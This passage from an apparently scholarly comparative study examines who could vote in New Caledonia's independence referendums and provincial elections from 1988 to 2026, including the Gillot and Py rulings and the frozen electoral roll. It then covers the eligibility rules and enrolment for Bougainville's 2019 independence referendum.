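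## New Caledonia, 2018–2021: an electorate closed to recent arrivals

The Treaty of Versailles let natives of Schleswig vote even if they had moved away. In New Caledonia, the argument was mostly about whether people who had moved there should be able to vote. France colonised New Caledonia, a group of islands in the south-west Pacific, in 1853. The islands' Indigenous people, the Kanak, are Melanesians who have lived there for about 4,000 years.

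Disease, colonial wars and the loss of land reduced the Kanak population in the nineteenth century, while France sent convicts and free settlers. Employers later brought in labourers from Asia. Around 1970, a nickel mining boom attracted thousands of people from mainland France and other French Pacific islands. Some of this immigration was deliberate policy. In 1972 the French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, wrote to a colleague that mass immigration of French citizens would help prevent a nationalist movement among the Indigenous people.

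The 1996 census counted 196,836 inhabitants, of whom 42.5% were Kanak and 37.1% were of European descent (United Nations, 2004). Another 8.4% came from families from Wallis and Futuna, a smaller French territory, and the rest were mainly Polynesian, Indonesian or Vietnamese. Most supporters of independence were Kanak, so they were likely to lose any vote open to all residents, and each new arrival made losing more likely.

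France held an independence referendum in New Caledonia in 1987 and required voters to have lived there for only three years. The independence parties boycotted it, independence lost by a huge margin, and the violence that had begun in 1984 resumed. In the spring of 1988, Kanak militants took gendarmes hostage in a cave on the island of Ouvéa.

### The accords of 1988 and 1998

That summer, the two main political groups made peace under the supervision of the French government. The Kanak and Socialist National Liberation Front (FLNKS) wanted independence, and the Rassemblement pour la Calédonie dans la République (RPCR) wanted New Caledonia to remain French. In the Matignon and Oudinot accords, they agreed to hold a referendum on independence after ten years, in which only people eligible to vote on the accords themselves, and their descendants, could vote.

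The FLNKS thereby accepted that existing settlers would vote, and the RPCR accepted that later arrivals would not. This was more generous to settlers than the terms in Western Sahara, where Moroccan settlers had no way to qualify to vote before Baker's plans. It also gave both sides some protection, since neither could gain by bringing in more people.

French voters approved the arrangement in a national referendum on 6 November 1988. Only people who had lived in New Caledonia since that date would be able to vote in 1998.

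As 1998 approached, both sides decided that a yes-or-no vote was too dangerous. On 5 May they signed the Nouméa Accord with the French government, which put off the decision for another 15 to 20 years. France would meanwhile hand over most powers of government, and the territory would get its own citizenship within French nationality, followed by up to three referendums on independence. On 8 November 1998, 72% of voters approved the accord under the ten-year rule, which left out 8,868 people, just under 8% of those on the ordinary electoral roll. The figure for those left out comes from *Rapport sur le projet de loi constitutionnelle* (Metzdorf, 2024), a report to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. Nicolas Metzdorf, a deputy from New Caledonia who opposes independence, wrote it in support of a bill to open up the provincial electorate, and he chose his figures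 to make that case.

### Three rolls

France wrote the accord into its constitution and in 1999 set out the details in an organic law, a statute ranking just below the constitution. New Caledonia has had three electoral rolls since then, and mixing them up causes much of the confusion about its politics. The roll sizes below are Metzdorf's figures for 2021.

| Roll | Who is on it | What it is for | People in 2021 |
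|---|---|---|---|
| General | French citizens who meet the ordinary rules | National, European and municipal votes | 220,273 |
| Referendum | People on the general roll who meet article 218 of the organic law | The votes on independence | 184,364 |
| Provincial | People on the general roll who meet article 188 of the organic law | The three provincial assemblies and the Congress | 177,157 |

The Congress is the territory's legislature. Its 54 members all sit in the provincial assemblies too, so one election fills both.

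The accord's negotiators meant the referendum roll to be the narrowest, because independence mattered more than an ordinary election. It ended up with about 7,200 more voters than the provincial roll, mainly because birth in the territory could qualify someone to vote on independence but not for the Congress.

The provincial roll, defined by article 188, also determines New Caledonian citizenship, and it is separate from the referendum roll (Chauchat 2007). The accord provided for this citizenship to become a nationality if voters chose independence. Some people could therefore vote to create a state whose citizenship they did not yet have a right to, much like the Prussian official's son who could vote in Schleswig.

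### Who could vote on independence

To vote in the referendums, a person had to be on the general roll and meet one of eight conditions in article 218, which amount to six routes. The voters in the table are invented, except for Mr and Mrs Schmidt, who took part in *Ms. Marie-Hélène Gillot v. France* (2002), a UN Human Rights Committee case.

| Route | What article 218 required | A voter who used it |
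|---|---|---|
| The 1998 electorate | The right to vote in November 1998, or residence since November 1988 without having registered, or an absence for family, work or medical reasons | Henri came from Lyon in 1985 and stayed. |
| Customary status | Civil status under Kanak custom instead of the French civil code | Jeanne is a Kanak nurse from the island of Lifou. |
| Birth | Birth in New Caledonia, and the centre of one's "material and moral interests" there | The Schmidts were born there but lived elsewhere for part of 1988–1998, so they could not vote in 1998. |
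| A parent's birth | A parent born in New Caledonia, and the centre of one's interests there | Paul, born in Marseille to a mother from Nouméa, the capital, moved there in 2012 to work and raise a family. |
| Long residence | Twenty years' continuous residence by the day of the vote, and no later than 31 December 2014 | Claire arrived from Bordeaux in November 1994. |
| Coming of age | Birth before 1989 and residence from 1988 to 1998, or birth later and a parent who met the 1998 conditions | Henri's son Lucas was born in Sydney in 1996. |

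The long-residence route required twenty years in New Caledonia by the end of 2014, so nobody who arrived after 1994 could qualify this way, however long they stayed. A person relying on residence alone needed to have been there for almost 24 years by the first referendum, in November 2018, and almost 27 years by the last, in December 2021.

Sophie Demaret, one of the people in the Gillot case, missed the twenty-year residence deadline by about six months at most. She must have arrived in New Caledonia in the first half of 1995 or soon after, because she had lived there for at least three years and four months by November 1998 but could not complete twenty years by the end of 2014. Paul, who came in 2012, could vote because of where his mother was born.

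Most routes to eligibility relied on documents, such as birth certificates and old electoral rolls. The vaguest requirement was the "centre of material and moral interests", which article 218 does not define. An official had to judge whether someone born in Nouméa who had spent years in Paris still had a home, a job or a family in the islands. The law counted time away for study, training, national service, work, illness or family reasons as residence, provided the person had lived in the territory beforehand.

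Anyone whom officials refused could appeal to an ordinary court, and the courts worked quickly. The 21 complainants in the Gillot case had all applied to take part in the November 1998 vote. The court in Nouméa ruled on their cases between 19 and 26 October, about two weeks before polling day. France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, dismissed their final appeals the following February. The vote had gone ahead without waiting for those appeals, so a victory would have come too late for the complainants to take part.

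### Gillot: the referendum roll

The 21 complainants were French citizens living in New Caledonia. After losing in the French courts, they turned to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They argued that citizens had an absolute right to vote where they lived, that article 218 discriminated by birth and descent, and that ten or twenty years was far too long a residence requirement. They also claimed that the accord was a deal between the FLNKS and the RPCR to keep everyone except the Kanak and the long-settled Europeans out of politics, and that the FLNKS was counting on a higher Kanak birth rate to win a later referendum.

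France answered that a vote on self-determination belongs to the people "concerned" by the territory's future, and that a large number of recent arrivals with weak ties to the territory should not be able to decide the vote. It conceded that it could not have limited the vote to one ethnic community, but said that article 218 applied the same tests to people of Melanesian, European and Wallisian origin.

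The Committee agreed with France in July 2002. It said the right to vote could be subject to objective and reasonable restrictions that served a legitimate purpose. It read that right together with the right of peoples to self-determination, and concluded that France could limit the vote to residents with strong enough ties. The criteria were objective, and because they were alternatives, a person with no family in the islands could still qualify through residence. The Committee thought its role was only to judge whether the number of years required was excessive, not to set it. It accepted twenty years because the accord itself covered about twenty years.

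The Committee considered the restrictions reasonable only if France applied them "strictly and solely to ballots held in the framework of a self-determination process" and they did not affect people's right to vote in other elections. It understood those to include presidential, parliamentary, European and municipal elections.

Some of the reasoning now looks weaker. The Committee was reassured that 20 of the 21 complainants would be able to vote in the final referendum, but that was because they had arrived before 1995, so the reassurance did not extend to people who came later. France had also told the Committee that the ten-year rule excluded about 7.5% of the resident population, and that future referendums would exclude a similarly small share unless the population changed greatly. In the referendums of 2018–2021, about one in six people on the general roll had no vote, more than twice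 that share. The Committee might still have approved the restriction, since it relied mainly on the purpose of the vote, but it never considered exclusion on this scale.

The Committee rejected the part of the claim about ethnic discrimination because the complainants had not supplied enough figures about who the excluded people were. It therefore left open how it would have ruled if they had shown that nearly all of the excluded belonged to a few communities.

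### Py: the provincial roll

Bruno Py, a law lecturer from mainland France, took a post at the university in Nouméa in September 1995. In 1999 officials refused to put him on the provincial electoral roll because he had not lived in the territory for ten years. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, pointing out that he wanted to vote for a legislature, not on independence.

In *Case of Py v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights accepted much of his argument. It held that the right to free elections applied to the Congress because the Congress passes laws, including some that can carry up to ten years in prison. The former European Commission of Human Rights, which used to examine complaints before they reached the Court, had accepted a four-year residence requirement in a region of northern Italy. But the Court said that ten years, the length of two terms of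 the Congress, "might appear disproportionate" for someone subject to these laws.

The Court still ruled unanimously for France. The European Convention on Human Rights allows for compelling local requirements in overseas territories, and the Court found such requirements in New Caledonia because the residence rule had helped to end a bloody conflict and the territory was in a "transitional phase" before deciding on independence.

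The judgment is therefore weaker support for restricting the vote than it first appears. Py might well have won if there had been no history of violence and the system had not been temporary. The Court was also judging a rule that let newcomers vote after ten years. Two years after the judgment, France removed that possibility for everyone who had arrived after the 1998 vote.

### Finding the missing voters

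A Kanak nurse like Jeanne easily met the requirements of article 218, but she could not vote if she had never registered on the general roll. People with little interest in French national elections had less reason to register, and the independence parties complained that thousands of Kanak were missing from the roll. They feared losing a close referendum because these people had not registered.

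The French parliament changed the registration rules in 2015 and again in 2018, before the first referendum. The second change followed a meeting in Paris on 2 November 2017 of the signatories' committee, made up of the parties to the Nouméa Accord. The committee wanted to "guarantee the legitimacy and sincerity" of the result, according to the *Projet de loi organique relatif à l'organisation de la consultation* of the Sénat, parliament's upper house. The Sénat passed the bill almost unanimously on 20 February 2018 (Chauchat 2018, *Les modifications récentes de la loi organique sur le corps électoral*).

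Officials would first put people on the general roll automatically if they met its ordinary residence rules. They could then add those who qualified under article 218 to the referendum roll, either automatically or on application. The state took over the work that had kept eligible people off the list, without changing who was eligible.

The general roll grew by 20,557 in 2018, after growing by about 7,300 the year before. Metzdorf's figures don't include how many of these people were Kanak, so we can't tell from them how far the campaign fixed the problem the FLNKS had raised. The independence parties still took part in the referendum, which suggests that they thought the roll was good enough. Gomès's *Rapport sur la proposition de loi organique*, on a later bill, went further and proposed automatic registration on the referendum roll for people born in New Caledonia, presuming that the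 centre of their interests was there.

### The three votes

Voters were asked each time whether they wanted New Caledonia to accede to full sovereignty and become independent. The percentages are Metzdorf's, and the first two roll sizes are rounded from the official results. The last column is the general roll minus the referendum roll for the same year, so it is approximate.

| Date | Referendum roll | Turnout | Yes | No | On the general roll but shut out |
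|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2018 | About 174,000 | 81.01% | 43.33% | 56.67% | About 35,000 |
| 4 October 2020 | About 181,000 | 85.69% | 46.74% | 53.26% | About 34,000 |
| 12 December 2021 | 184,364 | 43.87% | 3.50% | 96.50% | About 36,000 |

The lead for staying French fell from 13 percentage points in 2018 to 6.5 in 2020. Most of the people excluded from voting had arrived after 1994 and were probably more opposed to independence than eligible voters, so admitting them would more likely have increased that lead than reversed it.

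The second and third referendums each had to be requested by a third of the Congress, or 18 members. Metzdorf writes that opponents of independence requested the 2020 vote and supporters requested the 2021 vote. Voters on the provincial roll elected the members of Congress, so they also had some influence over whether these referendums were held.

The independence parties then boycotted the vote they had asked for. Covid-19 had begun to spread in the islands in September 2021, and the parties wanted a later date because many Kanak families were in mourning and campaigning was hard. The French government kept to 12 December, and the FLNKS told its supporters not to vote.

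The No side's share rose to 96.5% because Yes voters stayed away. It received at most about 78,000 votes, fewer than in 2020.

This dispute was about the date of the referendum, not who could vote. Article 218 defined the electorate, as it had in 2018 and 2020, when more than four-fifths of registered voters took part. In 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, refused to annul the result. The French government treated the process as finished, but the independence parties do not accept that the last vote settled anything. Agreement on the electorate had been enough to bring both sides to the first two referendums, but not to the third, because they disagreed about when to hold it.

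### How the provincial roll froze

Article 188, which governs the provincial roll, admitted three groups: people who met the conditions to vote in November 1998, people listed in an "annex table" who had lived in the territory for ten years, and certain children of people in either group. The annex table listed voters on the general roll who did not qualify for the special roll.

The accord did not make clear whether this meant the table of 1998 or one that officials would update. Someone who arrived in 2001 could vote for the Congress from 2011 if officials updated the table, but never if they did not. The dispute resembled the one over who the Spanish census had "omitted" in Western Sahara, which arose from a similarly vague phrase.

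In March 1999 the Constitutional Council, which checks French laws against the constitution, chose the updated table. It reasoned that only explicit wording in the accord could have justified permanently excluding French citizens. Roch Wamytan, who negotiated for the FLNKS, told Metzdorf that the freeze had been implicit in 1998, that "clumsy drafting" had left it out, and that his side would not have signed without it. Two RPCR signatories, Simon Loueckhote and Bernard Deladrière, said they had agreed to a ten-year wait for everyone. A leaflet the French government distributed before the 1998 vote supports their account, because it described citizens as people with ten years' residence and set no cutoff date for arrival.

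The text better supported the RPCR signatories' case. But under their reading, people who arrived after 1998 would start to qualify around 2009, and the FLNKS threatened to reject the whole settlement. In February 2007, parliament amended the constitution to define the annex table as the one from 1998. The Assemblée nationale committee that examined the amendment described the special electorate as essential to the balance of the accords. Opponents of independence never accepted the change, which parliament made without a local agreement. The prime minister, Dominique de Villepin, assured parliament that the freeze would affect only the elections of 2009 and perhaps 2014, but it was still in force in 2019.

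The frozen rule also excluded people neither side had considered. Suppose a Kanak woman was born in 1984 to parents who voted in 1998. She could vote for the Congress at 18, but her son, born in 2006, could not, because his parents had been too young to qualify in 1998 and his grandparents' eligibility did not count. The Conseil d'État pointed out in 2023 that an electorate defined this way would eventually die out.

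Raphaël Romano, who leads an association that campaigns against the freeze, arrived in 1999. He told Metzdorf that he could not vote in provincial elections and had passed this "defect" on to his children, who were born in New Caledonia. He could not vote on independence either, but under article 218 his children could have, once they were adults with their lives centred there.

### How many people did the freeze exclude?

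Metzdorf mainly argues that the excluded share grew out of control. His table shows it rising from 7.9% in 1998 to 23.9% in 2023, when the annex table listed 42,595 people. But he divides the excluded by the general roll up to 2013 and by the smaller provincial roll from 2014, which makes the later shares look bigger. Measured against the general roll throughout, the share rose from 7.9% to 19.3%.

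Much of that rise happened between 2017 and 2018, when the excluded share of the general roll went from 15% to nearly 20%. Officials were registering people for the referendum in 2018, and the annex table gained 13,241 names that year. Many of those people must have already been living in the territory but were not counted until they were registered. After 2018 the excluded share hardly changed.

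In 2023 the French High Commission, which represents the state in New Caledonia, estimated that 25,709 people were not on the provincial roll despite having been born in the territory or lived there for ten years. The forecast when parliament introduced the freeze was 8,327 extra exclusions by 2019.

### The 2024 bill and the riots

In 2024 the French government proposed to give the vote in provincial elections to everyone on the general roll who was born in New Caledonia or had lived there for ten years. It argued that the transitional period had ended with the third referendum. The independence parties saw the proposal as a way of making the Kanak a smaller minority in the one electorate they had protected, and wanted any change to be part of a wider agreement on the territory's future.

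The Sénat passed the bill, and riots broke out when the Assemblée nationale took it up in May. According to Public Sénat's *Nouvelle-Calédonie : le gouvernement s’appuie sur un texte du Sénat*, 14 people died and the damage came to several billion euros. The government dropped the bill after President Macron dissolved the Assemblée nationale in June. Emmanuel Tjibaou, a pro-independence deputy, later told an Assemblée nationale committee that the bill had triggered the unrest. It surely did, though unemployment, inequality and anger about the 2021 referendum had already made unrest more likely.

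Parliament postponed the provincial elections due in May 2024 three times, partly because of the dispute over the roll. Metzdorf had warned that a court might annul an election held with the frozen electorate. In 2025 a resident challenged the voting rules in articles 188 and 189, objecting that French citizens who had settled permanently could not vote for the assemblies that taxed them (Cour de cassation, 2025).

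The Constitutional Council rejected the challenge in September 2025. It ruled that the contested part of article 188 did not violate equal and universal suffrage or the principle that citizens consent to taxes through their representatives, according to a later judgment of the Cour de cassation. This removed the main constitutional reason for delaying the elections. The communist group in the upper house accused the government of having invented a legal crisis to put them off (Sénateurs CRCE, 2025). The ruling does not prove that, because the Conseil d'État had given the government real grounds for concern. It also leaves open whether the European Court would accept a freeze that it did not consider in Py's case.

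### Bougival and the vote of April 2026

In July 2025 politicians from both camps signed an agreement at Bougival, near Paris. It would have created a "State of New Caledonia" within the French constitution, with its own nationality. Newcomers would have been able to vote in provincial elections after 15 years' residence, or ten years from 2031.

According to the Sénat report, the constitutional bill left approval of the new arrangement to the electorate of article 218, which was to vote before 26 April 2026. Voters on the old referendum roll, which both sides had already used, would have decided whether to approve a new electorate. This was a sensible way around the boundary problem, but it required enough agreement to hold the vote. The FLNKS had turned against the accord, while other independence politicians still supported it. The Assemblée nationale rejected the bill in April 2026, so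 no referendum took place.

### The vote for people born in the territory

With elections due on 28 June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu tried a smaller change. A year earlier, Georges Naturel, a senator from New Caledonia who opposes independence, had introduced a bill to give the provincial vote to people born there. An estimated 10,575 people on the general roll would gain that vote. Residents born elsewhere would still have to meet the old conditions, however long they had lived there.

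Lawyers doubted whether this was possible, because the freeze was in the constitution and Naturel's bill would amend only the organic law. *Le pari risqué de Sébastien Lecornu*, an article in the New Caledonian weekly DNC, explained that the Conseil d'État thought a real unfreezing required a change to the constitution, but that an organic law could make "adjustments". It was unclear whether the bill would count as an unfreezing or an adjustment.

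The Assemblée nationale passed the bill on 20 May by 386 votes to 127 (El Baghouani, 2026, *France : le Parlement adopte l’élargissement du corps électoral en Nouvelle-Calédonie*). The Constitutional Council approved it eight days later, reasoning that birth in the territory is a sign of lasting ties to it, that the electorate remained restricted, that the population had changed since 1998, and that the change reduced the departure from universal suffrage (Decloitre, 2026, *French Constitutional Council approves changes to New Caledonia’s electoral roll*). Parliament rejected a proposal to admit about 1,700 people who had been spouses or civil partners of qualified voters for at least five years.

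Tjibaou opposed the law, saying that nobody could alter the electorate "without the agreement of the colonised people". But he had told the Assemblée nationale committee during the Bougival debates that the FLNKS had already agreed to Naturel's proposal. In 2026 he seems to have objected to France acting before a wider settlement, rather than to these particular voters. That would make sense, since a birth rule admits the descendants of Kanak voters as well as the children of French arrivals. The Sénat committee cited a "relative local consensus" when it recommended the bill, which had not existed in 2024.

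Officials automatically added people born in the territory who were on the general roll. *Provinciales : ces natifs qui votent pour la première fois* (Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes, 2026) puts the number enrolled this way at 10,519. The final provincial roll had 192,584 names, according to *Provinciales : 192 584 électeurs inscrits sur la liste électorale spéciale* (Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes, 2026). Public Sénat gives 218,789 people for the general roll that spring, so about 26,000 still had no provincial vote, and the excluded share had fallen from 17% to 12%.

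### The June 2026 elections

The elections took place peacefully, with about 2,400 police and gendarmes on duty. Turnout was 63.71%, down from 66.50% in 2019, AFP's *Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026) reported. The official results, in Decloitre (2026), in *Official results confirmed for New Caledonia’s provincial elections*, gave the Congress the following composition:

| Group | Seats out of 54 |
|---|---|
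| Loyalists and Rassemblement, for staying French | 24 |
| FLNKS, for independence | 16 |
| UNI-Palika, for independence | 7 |
| Dynamique autochtone, for independence | 3 |
| Éveil océanien, a centrist party with mainly Wallisian and Futunian support | 4 |

The main loyalist group gained five seats, mostly from more moderate opponents of independence. According to DNC's *Provinciales 2026 : comme un bis repetita* (2026), the parties clearly opposed to independence lost one seat overall and Éveil océanien gained one. The three independence groups therefore still held 26 seats in total, and neither camp had a majority.

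Admitting people born in the territory had not upset the balance that both sides had been fighting over. The result is weak evidence of how those people voted, because they made up only 5.5% of the roll and the number of seats for each province is fixed. But it should make it harder for either side to claim that this change to the roll gave its opponents control of the territory.

Lecornu wanted to start negotiating a comprehensive agreement as early as July, after the new Congress chose its president on the 10th. The parties still had to settle provincial voting rights for long-term residents born elsewhere, and whether there would be another independence referendum. Any such referendum would also require a decision on who could vote, because the deadline of 31 December 2014 in article 218 excludes a larger share of the population each year as people keep arriving.

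## Bougainville, 2019: residents plus people with ties from elsewhere

Bougainville is a group of islands at the eastern end of Papua New Guinea, with 300,000 to 350,000 inhabitants who see themselves as ethnically and culturally distinct from the rest of the country. In the 2019 referendum, a newcomer from anywhere in Papua New Guinea could vote after living there for six months, and people who lived elsewhere could vote if they had a family tie to the region. In New Caledonia, by contrast, a person who moved there in 1995 and never left could still be too recent an arrival to vote on independence in 2021.

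In the 1960s, prospectors found copper and gold in Bougainville's Panguna valley. The mine that followed filled the valley with waste and paid local landowners very little. Their revolt grew into a civil war that killed some 15,000 people before a ceasefire in 1998, according to Tahiti Infos' *Bougainville fustige le refus de la Papouasie Nouvelle-Guinée de lui accorder l’indépendance* (2026). The Bougainville Peace Agreement of 30 August 2001 gave the region its own government and promised a referendum 10 to 15 years after that government's first election, held in 2005. Independence had to be one of the choices, but Papua New Guinea's parliament would make the final decision.

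### From one sentence to a full rule

*Basic Documents on the Constitutional Arrangements for the Bougainville Referendum* reproduces paragraph 315 of the agreement, which covers the voters in a single sentence. The electorate would be the same as for national elections in Bougainville, "plus non-resident Bougainvilleans", and the two governments would work out the detailed criteria later. Papua New Guinea already had rules for its national elections, so most of the future roll was settled and only the eligibility of non-residents remained to be negotiated.

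The following year Papua New Guinea's parliament passed *The Organic Law on Peace-Building in Bougainville* (2002). Section 55 required the two governments, before they agreed on a referendum date, to agree in writing on what tie a non-resident needed to vote. A government could have dragged out those talks to avoid the vote, but the law sent any disagreement to a dispute procedure, and the constitution did not allow the vote to be delayed past the fifteenth year.

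After consulting Bougainvilleans who lived elsewhere, the governments' leaders met in the town of Arawa on 29 June 2018 as the Joint Supervisory Body, which oversaw the peace agreement. They decided that a non-resident voter would have to be a Bougainvillean as defined by the region's own constitution and be entitled to enrol in an electorate elsewhere in Papua New Guinea (*Agreed Record of Outcomes*, 2018). The second condition would probably have excluded people living abroad, since Papua New Guinea's electorates cover only places within the country.

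That condition had gone by 27 February 2019, when Prime Minister Peter O'Neill and Bougainville's president, John Momis, issued the final criteria. The National Gazette's *Notice under Section 55 of the Organic Law on Peace-Building in Bougainville* (2019) required a family tie and the right to vote under the national constitution, wherever the person lived. Together with the rule for residents, this produced the following electorate:

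| Condition | People living in Bougainville | People living elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to the region | Six months' residence immediately before enrolling | Membership of a clan that owns customary land in Bougainville, marriage to a member, or a parent who is a member |
| Citizenship | Papua New Guinea | Papua New Guinea |
| Age | 18 | 18 |

The constitution also barred people serving more than nine months in prison and anyone recently convicted of an election offence from voting. In June 2019 the organisers required voters to have been born by 12 October 2001. They later changed the rule to require voters to be 18 by the first day of polling, 23 November, so people born in the six weeks after 12 October 2001 could also vote.

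Some invented examples show how the two halves of the rule worked. Peter, a teacher from the mainland city of Lae, took a job in Bougainville in January 2019 and could enrol that July. Mary was born in Arawa in 1980, when her parents, both mainlanders, were working at the mine. She was living in Port Moresby, the national capital, in 2019 and could not vote. Official summaries mentioned a tie "by birth", but in the notice this meant birth into a clan. In Schleswig, by contrast, the son of a Prussian official posted there could vote because he was born in the territory.

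Some Bougainvillean clans pass membership through the mother and others through the father. If a man from a matrilineal clan married a mainlander and settled in Lae, his children would not belong to his clan unless it adopted them under custom. Even without adoption, they could vote because their father was a member, but their own children could not qualify through him. The rule treated mothers and fathers more equally than the one in Western Sahara, where children could qualify through a Saharan father born in the territory but not through a Saharan mother born there.

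### Enrolment in the wards

The peace agreement made the national and regional electoral authorities jointly responsible for the vote. They worked through the Bougainville Referendum Commission, which had three members from each government and Bertie Ahern, a former Irish prime minister, as chairman.

The commission started with a poor electoral roll. Baker and Oppermann (2020), who observed the referendum with a university team, write that observers at the 2015 regional election saw polling stations turn away up to 30% of would-be voters because officials could not find their names. After consulting local leaders and civil society groups, the organisers decided to repair the 2015 roll rather than start again.

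They did this in three phases, described in *Elections in Bougainville, Papua New Guinea* (2019), a guide by IFES, an international organisation that supports elections. Bougainville has 441 wards, and each community government had a ward recorder who kept a register of residents. The recorders first compared the old roll with their registers, marking errors, people who no longer qualified and residents whose names were missing. They then went door to door to check each household and take new claims. Finally, in September 2019, the commission displayed the preliminary roll in every ward so that people could check for their own names and object to other people's.

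Recorders could usually establish residence easily, because neighbours knew whether someone had lived in the village for the required six months, and nobody needed to ask where that person's father was born. The law also let people count a family, clan or work residence, and a temporary absence did not interrupt the six months.

An objector had to be on the same roll as the person he challenged and had to deposit four kina, the national currency, which he lost if the objection was frivolous. The person challenged had a month to answer. An officer who rejected a claim had to tell the claimant why and explain the right to appeal to a court. In Western Sahara, the United Nations had not planned to give reasons, and nearly everyone it refused then appealed.

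The display of the roll brought in more than 5,000 new voters, according to IFES. RNZ's *Record number of Bougainville voters enrolled for referendum* (2019) quotes a lower count from Ahern, who said that over 4,000 people had used the display to correct errors, report double entries or enrol. Voters could also check the roll by text message.

### Enrolment elsewhere

Bougainvilleans in the rest of Papua New Guinea had about two weeks, from mid-June to 1 July, to enrol in person at their provincial electoral office. Many worked at remote mines and could not get there. After complaints, the commission sent staff for two days in July to the Lihir, Ok Tedi and Porgera mines and to a sugar estate at Ramu, Loop PNG reported.

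For the first time, Papua New Guinea also enrolled voters abroad. The commission chose the four places with the most Bougainvilleans: Honiara and Gizo in Solomon Islands, and Brisbane and Cairns in Australia. Enrolment in each place was open for only a few days, and applicants had to come in person. Only people already on the roll could later vote by post.

Non-residents could have had difficulty proving their eligibility. The roll might have depended on whether a clan recognised someone who had grown up far away, much as the roll in Western Sahara depended on the sheikhs. A witness had to check that each claim was true before signing it, or face a fine, and the commission reviewed the forms in Bougainville. Any mistakes affected a small part of the roll, because residents did not have to belong to a clan.

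### The roll and the result

The final roll had 206,731 names, about 20% more than in 2015. Of these, 194,016 were residents and 12,715 (6%) were non-residents. Men slightly outnumbered women.

Voters could choose between "Greater Autonomy", meaning more powers within Papua New Guinea, and "Independence". The ballot paper reminded them that the two governments would discuss the outcome and that parliament would decide. Mobile teams took the vote to 829 polling places from 23 November 2019. The totals below come from Kolova (2020), in *Voter Experiences during Bougainville’s 2019 Independence Referendum*, and the percentages are calculated from them:

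| | Votes | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 176,928 | 97.7% |
| Greater autonomy | 3,043 | 1.7% |
| Invalid | 1,096 | 0.6% |
| All votes cast | 181,067 | 100% |

Turnout was 87.6%. Without the invalid papers, independence won 98.3%.

Officials mixed the ballots from all areas before counting them, so nobody knows how the non-residents voted, but their votes could not have changed the result. Even if all 12,715 voted for independence, it would still have won without them, by 164,213 to 3,043. To reverse the result, opponents would have needed almost 174,000 more votes for autonomy, nearly as many as there were residents on the roll.

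The rule for newcomers made no difference either. The published figures call everyone on the residents' roll a "resident Bougainvillean", so they don't show how many voters were mainlanders like Peter. But at most 3,043 people of any origin voted against independence, some of them by accident. A police officer told Kolova that 13 voters had held the paper upside down and marked the wrong box.

### Who objected

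Desmond Ponpon criticised the rule for residents, asking why the criteria for Papua New Guinea's elections should govern a vote on Bougainville's future. He said the region's struggle was "not a five-year determination" and that six months in Bougainville should not entitle other citizens to take part. Momis replied that paragraph 315 and the organic law had given them the vote, according to The National's *Momis discusses eligibility to vote*. Ponpon said he respected the explanation but did not change his mind.

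Momis had shown that the rule was binding, but not that it was right. Ponpon's complaint has some merit, since Peter might have helped to create a country and then gone home to Lae at the end of the school year. The Kanak parties in New Caledonia had objected to recent arrivals for much the same reason. But a vote for Bougainvilleans alone would have excluded a mainlander who had lived there for thirty years, and officials would have had to check the clan ties of some 200,000 people instead of 12,715. A longer residence requirement would have met most of Ponpon's objection with far fewer drawbacks, though it would have required reopening the peace agreement.

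The commission declined to defend the criteria on their merits. In the Bougainville Referendum Commission's *BRC Media Statement on Enrollment Procedures* (2019), its chief officer, Mauricio Claudio, called it a "neutral 'umpire'" and pointed out that the two governments had set the date, the question and the conditions for voting. This was true, and the division of roles protected the people compiling the roll from disputes over the criteria. In Western Sahara, the UN Secretary-General had written the five criteria himself, so a party that disliked them was in dispute with the same organisation that was identifying the voters.

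Emigrants complained that they were being left out. A Bougainvillean woman who had become an Australian citizen could not vote, even if she was a dual citizen or her clan still held land for her. As the notice was worded, her husband from Lae could have voted through his marriage to her if he was a citizen only of Papua New Guinea. Others had the right documents but lived too far from the four centres. Loop PNG reported that Ahern acknowledged some people would miss out for both reasons. He said the law set the citizenship condition, the commission had limited money, and meeting applicants face to face was the best way to keep ineligible people off the roll.

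Some eligible people never applied, and others missed the vote. Kolova, an official of the Bougainville government who interviewed scrutineers after the vote, heard of Bougainvilleans living illegally in Solomon Islands who feared that enrolling would expose them. Teachers and health workers in rural parts of the mainland could not reach a polling place. In one province an official opened the poll on a Saturday instead of the advertised Monday and Tuesday, so people who came on those days missed it.

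The roll had mistakes too. In the mainland town of Kundiawa, more than 20 people arrived with slips proving that they had enrolled, but only six were on the final roll. The others had to cast provisional votes, which officials set aside until they had checked the names. Across the referendum, officials admitted 7,528 of the 10,429 provisional votes and rejected 2,901. This system slowed the count, but Baker and Oppermann thought it worked well because it kept arguments about names away from the polling places.

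### Why the roll caused so little trouble

The rule helped, because for 94% of the roll it relied on a fact that neighbours could confirm, and it copied an electorate that already existed. Paragraph 315 contained no phrase as troublesome as the one about Saharans "omitted" from the Spanish census. The governments had also agreed on the principle 18 years before the vote.

But almost nobody had anything to gain by disputing the names on the roll. Baker and Oppermann doubt that ordinary elections in Bougainville will match the referendum's standards, because the referendum took place with near-consensus among voters and without competitive politics. With the same number of valid votes, a 51% to 49% win for independence would have meant a lead of about 3,600 votes. The 12,715 non-residents could have supplied that lead, and the 2,901 rejected provisional votes would have been almost enough to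 cancel it. The losing side would then have had reason to challenge the non-residents' eligibility, including who had vouched for clan members in Cairns.

The national government had even less reason to worry about who could vote, because the agreement that promised the referendum also let parliament refuse the result. Bougainville's leaders needed a result that would put moral pressure on parliament, which could more easily have dismissed a vote that excluded resident mainlanders. This may be why they defended the six-month rule against critics on their own side, though Momis cited only the agreement and the organic law.

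The two governments did fight over the rules for parliament's vote, which could decide the outcome. Neither the constitution nor the peace agreement specified how parliament should make its decision, according to the National Indigenous Times' *PNG parliament delays vote for Bougainville independence*. Bougainville's government argued that parliament was obliged to ratify such a clear result and that a simple majority was enough, while the national government wanted at least two-thirds, according to the De Facto States Research Unit at the University of Tartu. The speaker eventually required three-quarters of the 118 members, which Bougainville's vice-president said broke existing agreements.

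The lack of controversy over the roll is good evidence that the rule was workable, but much weaker evidence that people would have accepted it in a close and binding vote. The first two referendums in New Caledonia were a harder test because the margins were much narrower, and both sides still accepted the electorate.

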